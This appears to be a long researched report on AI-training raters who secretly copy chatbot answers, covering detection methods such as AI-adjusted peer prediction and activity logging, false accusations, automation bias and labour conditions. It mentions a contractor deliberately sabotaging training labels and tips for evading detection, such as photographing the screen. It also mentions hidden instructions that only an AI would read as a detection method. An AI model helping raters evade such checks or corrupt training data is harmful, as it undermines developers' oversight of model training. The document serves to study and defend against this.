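Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox on the record that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, that it invests in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Mercor gave no figures, so the evidence that dismissals are frequent comes from anonymous workers, who can see only part of the operation. These workers see the people who got caught, so their accounts are little help in estimating how many others use AI undetected.

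Cox also spoke to a fourth anonymous contractor, who had trained models for several companies. The contractor sometimes clicked at random and sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, hoping to sabotage the training, but wasn't sure it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating too. Ordinary gold questions would probably catch this contractor, but a check for AI use would not.

### Detecting a copied answer

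Scale's supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, another automatic detector, while reviewers on OpenAI's projects have to trust their own judgement. Judging by eye has some value. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study independently rated how likely each participant was to have used AI, and their ratings mostly matched the evidence from pasting and admissions, though they missed 11 people whom the other evidence had flagged and suspected six whom it hadn't. Their task was easier because many participants had made no effort to disguise a chatbot's style. Telling a chatbot to write two plain sentences without dashes removes several of the clues.

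Speed is an unreliable sign that a rater used AI. It was one of the two most common signs among researchers in Velutharambath's survey who had noticed AI use, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were if anything slower than other participants, with a median of ten minutes against six. That difference may come from the platforms, since 41 of the 46 suspects were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all the participants who weren't suspected were on Prolific. A rater who knows that reviewers look at speed can also wait before submitting.

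AI-text detectors look for patterns in wording, so they cannot help when the answer is a single click. An A that a rater copied from a chatbot is identical to an A that she chose after four minutes of reading. A requester can ask her to explain each choice in writing, but she can have the chatbot write the explanation too, as with the fake thought processes at Scale. Explanations do give reviewers something to read, but they also slow down honest raters.

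Records of a rater's computer activity help a little to detect AI use. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched to another browser tab at least as many times as there were written questions. This rule agreed with their other evidence 80% of the time, compared with 77% for simply assuming that nobody used AI. They suggest stronger measures for future studies, including screen recordings, locked-down browsers and hidden instructions that only an AI would read. A rater can get round all of these by photographing the screen with her phone. The remaining option is to compare her choices over many items with those of popular AI models, which requires a statistical method instead of a text detector.

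### False accusations

Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of the raters who use AI and wrongly suspect 5% of those who don't. Among 1,000 raters, the result depends heavily on how many use it:

| Raters who use AI | Correctly accused | Wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 264 | 34 | 11% |
| 80 | 64 | 46 | 42% |

These error rates are only an illustration, but with any imperfect test, the share of flagged raters who are innocent grows as a ban succeeds and fewer raters use AI. A reviewer who assumes AI use is still as common as it was at the start of a project will be too suspicious later.

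An innocent rater who is dismissed loses her income, and the requester loses a trained worker and perhaps all her past ratings. She may also have little chance to defend herself. On Appen's platform, a rater who fails a gold question can argue that the answer key is wrong. But on the OpenAI projects, reviewers must not reveal why they suspect a rater of using AI. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also prevents an innocent rater from explaining that she writes formally or drafts her comments in another program.

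Workers are sometimes punished by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that Scale AI had left open to the public. Some labelled workers as cheating, and some listed people as mistakenly banned. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath's survey who had noticed AI use, 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers and 16% had withheld pay. Velutharambath and colleagues worry that researchers punished people based on unreliable signs of AI use.

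False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. The threat of dismissal encourages a rater to do her own work only if cheating makes dismissal more likely. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of cheaters. If they wrongly suspect 20% of honest raters instead of 5%, the extra risk from cheating falls from 75 percentage points to 60. Honest raters may also spend time making their comments look human instead of looking for mistakes.

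### What harm AI-made ratings do

An answer from an AI isn't necessarily worse than one from a person. In the second Prolific study, summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstract's important keywords, and human ones kept 31%. A requester who only wanted good summaries might have been satisfied, but could have bought them for less from the chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating. Some requesters openly allow it, and the harm depends on what the requester wanted from a person.

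#### Variety of human views

The AI-written summaries were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity against 27% for human ones. Xu and Malkin found the same with opinions. Suspected AI answers to a question about drone data resembled each other more closely than the other answers did, even though they covered more themes (a median of four, against one). Asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants.

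For a developer trying to learn what people prefer, many copies of one opinion are more dangerous than random clicks. Suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer answer A, and 30% of all raters take a shortcut:

| What the 30% do | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 57% |
| Copy a model that prefers A | 72% |
| Copy a model that prefers B | 42% |

If the 30% copy a model that prefers B, the wrong answer wins. In this example, about one rater in six is enough to reverse the result.

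#### Independent error-finding

Variety matters less where an answer is either right or wrong, and a chatbot may well be more accurate than a hurried rater. But requesters often ask two people to check the same work because each may notice something the other missed. If each independently misses one error in five, together they will overlook only 4%. If both ask the same chatbot, and it also misses one in five, they will overlook 20%. The errors it misses may be the ones the developer needs people to find, especially if a similar model wrote the answers.

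Copying can also hide the problem from the developer. Companies compare AI judges with human raters to decide how far to trust the judges. Suppose an AI judge agrees with careful raters on 75% of comparisons. If 30% of the raters copy their choices from that judge, measured agreement rises to 82.5%, and the judge looks better than it is.

#### Later training

Cox connects the dismissals with model collapse, in which models that train on AI-generated text get worse. The 2026 review of contamination also warns that answers to online studies that were shaped by AI can end up in future models' training data. This is plausible, but neither Cox nor the researchers who measured AI use trained a model on the copied work, so they can't show how much damage it does.

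Developers also use AI-made labels deliberately, so such labels are not harmful in themselves. Developers who do this know which labels came from a model, and they can choose the model and limit its share of the data. A rater who secretly copies a chatbot's answers takes away that control, and the developer pays human rates for a label its own model could have supplied.

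## Rewarding what a rater adds to an AI's answer

Under the usual checks, a rater may earn full pay for copying a chatbot's answers. A requester can instead pay raters only for what they add to an AI's answer. It can also record how they work, or give them all the same AI assistant and pay them to correct its mistakes.

### Why the usual checks miss copied answers

Gold questions need answers that are certain, and chatbots do best on clear-cut questions. Liu and colleagues choose gold questions by a reward model's confidence, which probably selects the ones that are easiest for an AI, because a reward model is usually a language model retrained to score answers. They didn't test this by giving the questions to chatbots.

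Comparing raters with each other doesn't help either, because two raters who copy the same chatbot will nearly always match. A rater who copies may also pass a self-consistency check, because a chatbot often gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

Chatbots also don't get tired or try harder for money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that promising the models money did not detectably change their performance. The paper suggests giving people similar tasks with and without a bonus to help spot those who rely on AI. This would be a weak test for raters, because bonuses often fail to improve honest people's accuracy too.

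However, many people who copy AI answers are careless in other ways. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, only 67% of suspected AI users got a simple multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 91% of the other participants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. Gold questions can still catch people who do this, but not someone who copies every answer from a chatbot.

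A requester could keep only the gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong. If chatbots get 95% of clear items right, experts would have to label about 1,000 items to find 50 such questions, and each new model would probably solve some of them.

### Taking the AI's answer out of the score

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on crowdsourced data that AI answers have corrupted, adapt peer prediction to this problem. Their method has four steps:

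1. The requester has its own chatbot answer the items in the batch.
2. It sorts the items into piles according to the chatbot's answers.
3. Within each pile, it measures how much more often two raters agree on the same item than on different items.
4. It averages the results, giving larger piles more weight.

For an AI answer k, the score is

Σ P(AI's answer is k) × [P(raters match on the same item | k) − P(raters match on different items | k)]

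where the sum covers every possible k. For questions with more than two possible answers, the method uses Shnayder and colleagues' broader definition of a match.

Suppose careful raters choose A on 70% of the items where the chatbot answers A. Two careful raters' answers to unrelated items will then match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If they agree on 66% of shared items, because both can see some of the chatbot's mistakes, they score 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08. A rater who copies the chatbot always chooses A, so a careful partner matches her 70% of the time on both shared and unrelated items, and she scores zero.

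If the chatbot chooses B on the other half of the batch, and careful raters follow it equally often there, the two methods give these scores:

| The two raters | Ordinary peer prediction | After sorting by the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One careful, one copying | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both copying | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, a rater with a careful partner earns more by copying than by doing the work, and raising the pay per point widens the gap. If the items are sorted first, careful work earns more than copying. Each point must be worth at least $7.50 to cover the rater's time if careful reading takes an extra 60 cents' worth of it. If a fifth of the other raters copy the requester's chatbot, a careful rater's average score falls to 0.064, and each point must be worth about $9.40.

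Luck has a large effect on scores this small. In this example, a test that passes at least 80% of careful raters and at most 5% of copiers would need about 200 shared items per rater.

### Which assumptions held

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method works against any kind of cheating if the requester's AI answers account for almost everything that copied answers have in common with each other and with the truth. This includes cheating by a rater who does the work and then blends her answer with a chatbot's, for example by marking a comment as hateful if either answer is "hateful".

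A weaker condition is enough if raters answer some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest. Within each pile, two careful raters' answers must have more in common than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful rater.

To test both conditions, the researchers had five language models each label the items in two datasets three times. The strict condition failed because, even when the same model produced all the labels, sorting the items by one set didn't remove everything the other two had in common. The weaker condition generally held, as long as the requester and the copiers used the same model. In one dataset, GPT-4's labels had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other. After the researchers sorted the items by a separate set of GPT-4 labels, the reverse was true.

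The scores therefore depend heavily on which model the requester chooses. Suppose the copiers all use a chatbot that disagrees with the requester's on 20% of items. Two copiers still agree on every shared item, but now on only 68% of unrelated items in the same pile, so they score 0.32, four times as much as a careful pair. If a fifth of the raters use that chatbot, copying can pay as well as careful work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a requester who doesn't know which model raters are copying should calculate each rater's score with several models and use the lowest.

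### Results with simulated cheaters

The larger dataset contains 10,461 preference questions, in which people recruited through Prolific compared two AI answers on a five-point scale. Each person labelled about 180 pairs. The smaller one contains 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers marked as hateful, offensive or toxic.

No dataset records which raters cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated the original raters as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4 on every item. Others picked labels at random, or gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The researchers then measured how well each scoring method separated cheaters from real raters, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The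 figures in brackets show how low the AUC fell in the worst tenth of the simulations.

| Task | Ordinary peer prediction | Adjusted for AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The adjustment made little difference on the comments but a large difference on preferences, the task closest to the work AI developers pay for. In the worst simulations on that task, the unadjusted method ranked cheaters above real raters more than half the time. Older methods worked well when few raters cheated or when each cheater copied a different model, because the cheaters then stood out from the other raters.

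An AUC of 0.85 still means a cheater outscores a real rater about one time in seven. That is too often to dismiss people on the score alone, though the score could help a requester decide whose work to review.

Real cheaters may also be harder to catch than simulated ones. They can switch between chatbots, change a few answers or copy only the long items. Zhang and colleagues didn't pay anyone according to the score, so they didn't test whether paying this way would make raters work harder. The models are old too: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models.

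### As AI answers get closer to human ones

The adjusted score rewards judgements that careful people share and the AI lacks, so there is less to reward as models improve. Suppose careful raters agree with the chatbot on 90% of items, so that two raters' answers to different items in the same pile match 82% of the time. If their answers to the same item match 84% of the time, they score 0.02, and each point must be worth $30 to cover the same 60 cents of effort. If they disagree with the chatbot on different items only because their tastes differ, they score zero, as does someone who copies all of the chatbot's answers.

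Zhang and colleagues warn of a worse outcome if AI becomes much more accurate than people. Raters might then share mistakes that the AI avoids. Two raters who confidently believe the same falsehood would give matching answers that differ from the AI's, and so earn a bonus.

This is already a risk in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that searches the web and judges whether a sentence is accurate. On 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited through Prolific. For work like this, a requester could use the method Gao and colleagues favour and compare some ratings with a trusted evaluator's. Raters would then earn nothing for shared mistakes, unless the evaluator made them too.

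### Recording how raters work

A requester can record how raters produce their answers instead of analysing the answers themselves. Researchers did this long before chatbots. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Rzeszotarski and Kittur proposed "task fingerprinting", which collects crowdworkers' clicks, scrolling and key presses.

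Pasting was the most useful sign of AI use in Xu and Malkin's study, but only when participants did it repeatedly. About 31% of people copied or pasted something at least once, often for innocent reasons. Pasted text sometimes revealed its source, as when one participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" from a button on the chatbot's page and deleted them before submitting. Mouse clicks didn't help identify AI users, since suspected users averaged 72 clicks and everyone else averaged 69.

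AI agents differ in the traces they leave. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers into the survey, while Claude's filled in the boxes without producing any of the usual keyboard signals. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* recommends also recording typing rhythm and mouse paths, which were hard for agents to imitate consistently in 2025. It notes that newer models were already adding small variations to their mouse movements.

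These records are much less useful when a rating is a single click. A rater can read a chatbot's verdict on her phone and then click on A without pasting anything or leaving the page. Xu and Malkin treat screen recording as a last resort because it invades people's privacy, but it could at least protect an honest rater. If a reviewer suspects that her comment came from a chatbot, a recording of her drafting it is better evidence than her word.

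### Asking for reasons

A requester that asks raters to explain their choices can compare the explanations with what its own chatbot would write. Zhang and colleagues sketch a way to extend their method to written answers, in which GPT-4 converts each text into 19 numbers before the comparison. They call this a preliminary step.

Asking for reasons can also discourage disagreement if raters are asked for them more often when they disagree. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures from companies' emissions tables. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's suggestion, but they had written the suggestions themselves and put errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures. They also rejected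 fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66%.

This is a bad tradeoff for a developer that needs people to find an AI's mistakes, even though accuracy did not fall. The developer can avoid the problem by asking raters for a reason both when they accept the AI's answer and when they reject it.

### Giving raters an approved assistant

If raters will use AI anyway, the requester can choose the tool and control what it shows. An early experiment, *Closing the Loop* (2023), gave people ChatGPT's explanations while they looked for undisclosed advertising in social media posts, and agreement between them rose by 17%. But they may have agreed more because they followed the same hints, so the increase doesn't prove they became more accurate.

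The danger is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on a machine's output and discounting information that contradicts it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, which had got three of the four right when the researchers asked it directly. Participants' accuracy was about 55% alone and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's answers.

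Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but their overall gain wasn't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 often contradicted itself under questioning, which helped some people catch its mistakes. A current model would probably contradict itself less often.

Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. They let the AI decide the sentences it was fairly confident about and gave people the other 280. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. This removed about 30 errors and took roughly 50 ratings for each one.

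The researchers then tested nine versions of the assistant on these difficult sentences. Search results with quotations from web pages raised individual raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's own verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong. Showing opposing arguments side by side avoided this drop but didn't improve accuracy either.

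With quotations and a majority vote, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many of the raters had done similar work in earlier rounds. When the researchers later returned to the same pool, individual raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A requester that introduces an assistant therefore has to keep testing whether it helps.

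Experts can rely too much on an assistant as well. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings were no more accurate on average with AI help. One of them looked only at the moments the AI had flagged and so couldn't find anything it had missed.

### Paying raters to correct the assistant

Poor incentives might explain some of this deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine earlier studies but not in four others. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without the bias all used experts doing work like their own. But experts also know more, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of incentives.

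In the emissions experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, everyone earned £1.95, and half the participants could get another 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer didn't improve accuracy or help people catch more of the wrong suggestions. For someone with an average chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% of base pay. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders had ignored even a bonus worth 10% of their base pay.

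More money might not have helped with the hardest errors. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. People sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than people who liked it, and this attitude mattered more than the bonus. A requester might gain more by training and selecting raters than by offering a small bonus.

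Recchia and colleagues also found no significant effect from a £6 bonus, which no participant earned. The bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated a participant's way of questioning the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, rather than on right answers. Neither experiment shows what would happen if raters earned a substantial sum for each mistake they corrected.

A requester who wants to pay raters for corrections can plant mistakes in the assistant's suggestions. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) did this for translation by adding false error marks to earlier ratings and asking new raters to revise those ratings. On average, raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them in place. Planted mistakes can serve as gold questions to identify these raters.

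If an assistant is right 90% of the time and the requester pays for correct final answers, a rater who accepts everything earns 90% of the bonus. Suppose instead that 100 test items contain ten planted mistakes. The requester pays $8 for each mistake a rater corrects and deducts $1 for each good suggestion she rejects, but never lets the total fall below zero. A careful rater who corrects eight mistakes and wrongly rejects two good suggestions earns $62, which just covers $60 worth of extra effort. A rater who accepts everything or rejects everything earns nothing. If only one item in ten is a test, the amounts must be ten times as large to cover her effort on the rest.

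A rater could still ask a second chatbot to check the first. If that worked, the requester would learn that it could have used the second chatbot directly.

### Banning or permitting AI help

A complete ban is easier to explain than a partial one. Xu and Malkin counted any AI assistance with a written answer as AI use, because they couldn't tell whether someone had used AI to polish her own ideas or had no ideas of her own. A rule that allowed polishing would be hard to enforce for the same reason. A developer also needs some people who judge without AI so that it can measure how often its AI judges differ from people.

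Enforcement is difficult. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that obstacles to AI use work only if getting around them is more trouble than the AI's help is worth. However, requesters can deal with suspicious answers without punishing anyone. Of the 44 researchers in their survey who had noticed AI use, 27% kept such answers with a warning label and 25% set them aside for separate analysis. A developer could pay for a doubtful batch but leave it out of training, although raters who learned of this would have less reason to avoid AI.

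If the requester lets raters use an approved AI assistant, they have one less reason to hide their use of AI, and the requester gets a record of what each rater saw. The requester can then measure how often a rater changed the AI's answer and whether her changes were right. But an honest rater who might have noticed a mistake on her own may accept it if the assistant's answer marks it as correct.

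Whether to ban AI help depends on the task. If the developer wants to know which of two replies people like, a rater has little to look up, and AI help mostly replaces her opinion with the model's. A ban seems right in that case, even though it is hard to enforce. For checking facts, a ban would deprive raters of a tool that is already more accurate than most of them. The developer could instead give them search results and quotations, hide the AI's verdict, and send them only the items on which the AI is unsure. It would also need to have some raters do the same items without help, because the fact-checkers stopped benefiting from their assistant as they gained practice.

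## Dismissal, future work and working conditions as incentives

A bonus covers one batch of work, but a rater who expects months of further work could also lose that work if the requester catches her skimming. Fear of rejection seemed to explain part of the effort in the proofreading experiment, and a contract rater can have far more to lose than one small payment.

### Why a job worth keeping encourages care

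The standard account of dismissal as an incentive is *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984). It describes a firm that can't watch its workers all the time and can punish those it catches shirking only by firing them. If a fired worker could get an equally good job the same day, she would lose nothing, so everyone would shirk. *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device* (Schlicht, 1985) also starts from the premise that dismissal has to leave the worker worse off. A firm can ensure this by paying her more than she could get elsewhere.

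Suppose a rating job is worth $10 an hour more to a rater than her next best option, and she expects another 200 hours of it, so losing the job would cost her $2,000. If skimming a batch carries a 5% chance of dismissal, it costs her $100 on average. If she expects only 20 more hours, the same risk costs her $10. If skimming saves her $40 worth of time, she will read carefully in the first case and skim in the second.

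Shapiro and Stiglitz derive the smallest premium that keeps a worker honest, where the premium is her hourly pay minus the cost of her effort and the value of her next best option:

premium ≥ e × (b + r) / q

Here e is what an hour of care costs her, q is the chance per hour that the firm catches her if she shirks, and b is the chance per hour that the job ends for some other reason. The interest rate r hardly matters over a few months. If skimming would save a rater $5 worth of effort an hour, the formula gives these premiums:

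| Expected hours left | Premium if skimming has a 1% chance per hour of detection | Premium if the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $2.50 an hour | $1.25 an hour |
| 20 | $25 an hour | $12.50 an hour |

The model assumes that the firm never fires a careful worker by mistake. But wrongful dismissals can be included in b, because for a careful rater they are another way for the job to end. If a faulty check removes careful raters about once every 200 hours, b and the premium both double in the top row. One rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people were "randomly let go" whether they had done a good or a bad job. Raters who believe this have less reason to be careful, even if they badly need the money.

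The premium also depends on a rater's other options. Many expert raters turned to this work because they couldn't find other jobs. The job site Handshake had over 16% fewer postings in August 2025 than a year earlier, and 26% more applications for each one, according to 凤凰网. A poor job market makes dismissal more frightening at no cost to the requester. Moving to another rating platform may also mean unpaid time, since 53% of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey weren't paid for the tests they took to qualify for jobs.

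### Projects that end without notice

Katya, the marketing writer, had worked on her first Mercor project for two days when it stopped. A few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. After that, her managers could hardly have motivated her with the threat of losing future work, because she had learned not to count on any.

*Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) describes similar uncertainty at Uber's AI-training business. Uber told two workers to expect 20 to 40 hours a week, but some contractors got none and had to check again the following week. One recruit who had agreed to a rate of $150 an hour never received any work. Uber dismissed another contractor about a week in without giving a reason. All four workers Bitter spoke to said the job paid better than similar ones they had held. Uber and Google didn't respond to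 requests for comment.

Ending a project without warning has one advantage for the requester. Raters who know that Friday is the last day have little to lose by skimming on Thursday, so not telling them may keep them careful until the end. But this works only until raters expect it. A rater who thinks any project may end within 20 hours will behave from the first morning as if she had 20 hours left.

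The threat of dismissal is stronger if a dismissed rater also loses every later project at the same company. The workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had typically been with their employer for a year and worked about 29 paid hours a week, so a vendor can offer far more work than one project. Vendors also have a reason to keep good raters. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says turnover is expensive because new workers need training and take time to become efficient.

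If a requester can't promise a long job, it could hold back part of the pay until the work has passed review. Chinese labelling platforms often do this, according to the ADM+S Centre. As Shapiro and Stiglitz explain, withheld pay is like a deposit that the worker loses if the firm says she shirked, and the firm can say so falsely to keep the money. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who was waiting for $20 to $30 from the platform Outlier when it suspended the account for an alleged breach of policy, without a proper explanation. Because nobody outside the company can check whether such an accusation is fair, these deposits deter people from taking the work as well as from cheating.

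Some dismissals may have nothing to do with quality. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, and that workers saw this as part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. In an earlier legal complaint, covered by Fortune (2025), a GlobalLogic task lead alleged that the company had fired him for raising pay issues. Google responded to the layoffs by saying that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not by Alphabet, Google's parent company (quoted by Goreja). If the allegations are true, the dismissals discouraged the remaining raters from speaking up, including about confusing instructions.

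### Reputation scores and first access to work

A reputation score lets one requester's judgement affect a worker's chances of getting work from the next, so even a two-hour job can have lasting consequences. Mechanical Turk's approval rating is meant to work this way. Each rejection lowers the rating most when a worker has few approved tasks. A worker with 20 approved tasks falls below the usual 95% minimum at her second rejection, while one with 1,000 can take 52 rejections and stay above it.

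Requesters also approve too much. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016), in *Boomerang*, observe that most workers and requesters on crowdsourcing platforms have high scores, even though the platforms suffer from poor work and unfair rejections. They attribute the high scores to social pressure to avoid negative feedback. A requester who gives an honest low score risks an argument, and most of the benefit goes to other requesters. A high score can therefore mean little. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, most of the highly rated workers on Mechanical Turk seemed to have used AI.

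Boomerang is a rating system in which the scores people give affect whom they work with later. Workers whom a requester rates highly get the earliest access to that requester's future tasks, so a requester who gives a careless worker top marks out of politeness also gives that worker early access to the next tasks. Tasks from the requesters a worker rates highly appear at the top of the worker's list. In field experiments, the feedback from both workers and requesters came closer to their private opinions. This result doesn't show how much harder people work to earn early access.

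Early access to tasks could be a valuable reward for contract raters. On Katya's second project, a manager would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone would rush to claim them before a progress bar reached zero. This race gives the most work to whoever is fastest. A requester could instead open the queue an hour earlier to raters who did well on hidden tests, which would cost it almost nothing.

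However, a good record at one AI contractor is hard to use at another. Confidentiality agreements prevent raters from describing their work in detail, and one rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that this hurts their résumés. The same secrecy makes it harder for applicants to learn how a company treats its raters. Shapiro and Stiglitz hoped that a firm known for unfair dismissals would struggle to recruit, but doubted that applicants would know enough about its record. Raters who discuss projects online are so afraid of breaking their agreements that they invent substitutes for the projects' code names.

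### Time limits, waiting and unexplained scores

AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran the most detailed survey of US raters' conditions. They tested their questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks between April and July 2025. They received 160 responses from employees of at least 28 vendors and interviewed 15 respondents. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and both groups campaign for better conditions, so the percentages describe these workers and not US raters in general.

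| Working condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Must meet an average estimated time for each task | 69% |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Get no pay for training | 26% |
| Find the standards for staying in good standing completely clear | 14% |
| Have been suspended at some point | 31% |

Some time limits also determine pay. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours. At $15 an hour, the task pays $1.25, so a rater who takes ten minutes earns $7.50 an hour. A former worker said that on some Outlier projects, a task that reached its time limit expired and paid nothing. One such task gave raters two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving. A rater who hasn't succeeded after an hour and fifty minutes has a strong incentive to submit something that only looks like a success.

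Unpaid waiting lowers a job's real hourly pay, which weakens the threat of dismissal. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent about 34% of their working time unpaid. At that rate, a job advertised at $25 an hour pays $16.50 for each hour at the desk. That is $1.50 more than a $15 job that pays for every hour, instead of $10 more, so a rater dismissed with 200 hours at the desk remaining would lose only $300 by moving to the $15 job.

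Pay cuts have a similar effect. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers whom Josh Dzieza interviewed for the feature said that, as projects went on, they had to do more in less time for lower pay. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than a nearly identical earlier one and had harder tasks. Mercor has defended one such cut, which followed a project called Musen. According to the technology site AI Productivity, Musen employed about 5,000 people, and Mercor said that the lower-paid project after it offered steadier work and more hours. In terms of incentives, this argument is reasonable if workers actually get the extra hours, because a premium of $5 an hour over 400 hours puts as much at stake as $10 an hour over 200.

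The effect of unclear standards is harder to judge. Ho's proofreaders worked harder when they didn't know exactly how many typos would earn the bonus, so a little uncertainty can help. But they knew that the requester was counting typos, whereas several raters in the survey didn't know what their employers were measuring or why a reviewer had rejected their work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described having to reach 97% accuracy with instructions that didn't cover many of the answers she had to rate. A rater who can't tell what would have earned a better score has reason to worry about losing her job but doesn't know how to improve.

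### Does hurrying make ratings worse?

These workers report pressure to hurry. This pressure plausibly makes their ratings worse, but that is an inference, because neither the survey nor the press investigations compared ratings made under short and long time limits.

The workers think quality suffers. One former Outlier worker asked how anyone could read an essay, grade it and write feedback in five minutes. In the survey, more than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and 33% said they did so every week. Skipping may protect the accuracy of each rating, but it leaves the developer with fewer judgements of long, difficult answers.

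Managers sometimes seem to have knowingly chosen speed over accuracy. A contractor recalled the head of a rating project for Google telling workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the contract. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini and move on instead of spending an hour on research. In cases like these, the threat of dismissal motivates raters, as Shapiro and Stiglitz would predict, but it pushes them to work faster rather than more carefully, because the requester can measure time exactly and accuracy only roughly.

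In late 2024, Google also changed its rule that raters could skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A spokesperson quoted by Android Authority said that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect Google's algorithms but help measure performance when combined. But combining ratings won't help if hurried raters all miss the same kind of error, such as a wrong dose in an answer's last paragraph.

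Older experiments suggest that the harm from time limits depends on the task. If Ho's slower proofreaders were more accurate because they took more time, giving them two minutes less would make them miss a little under one more typo in 20. But extra time didn't clearly help with transcribing accented speech or with the Nairobi students' puzzles. So a time limit that ruins fact-checking might do little harm when raters are making a quick choice between two tones of voice.

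A developer could find out quite cheaply whether more time per item makes raters more accurate on its own tasks. It would give a random half of its raters five minutes per item and the other half ten, mix the same hidden test questions into both groups' work, and compare the scores. It should also compare how many items each group skipped, since a group that skips hard items will look more accurate than it is.

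Low wages, poor training and confusing instructions could also explain bad ratings. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they were assigned tasks at least several times a week that they hadn't been adequately trained for. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work. If that guess is roughly right, giving raters more time would solve the smaller part of the problem.

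### Monitoring and evasion

Mercor requires its contractors to install software called Insightful, which times their work to the second and records what they do on their computers. The company may dock their pay for time the software classes as unproductive. Contractors who don't type for a few minutes get a message asking whether they have been working. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that the company monitors contractors to make sure they work during the hours they bill and don't use AI to do the job. A spokeswoman said that Mercor had caught some people doing so.

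In the earlier formula, monitoring and pay are substitutes. Raising the chance of detection from 1% to 2% an hour lowers the premium for a 200-hour job by $1.25 an hour. But if raters dislike the monitoring software enough to want an extra $2 an hour, the requester loses money even if the software is free.

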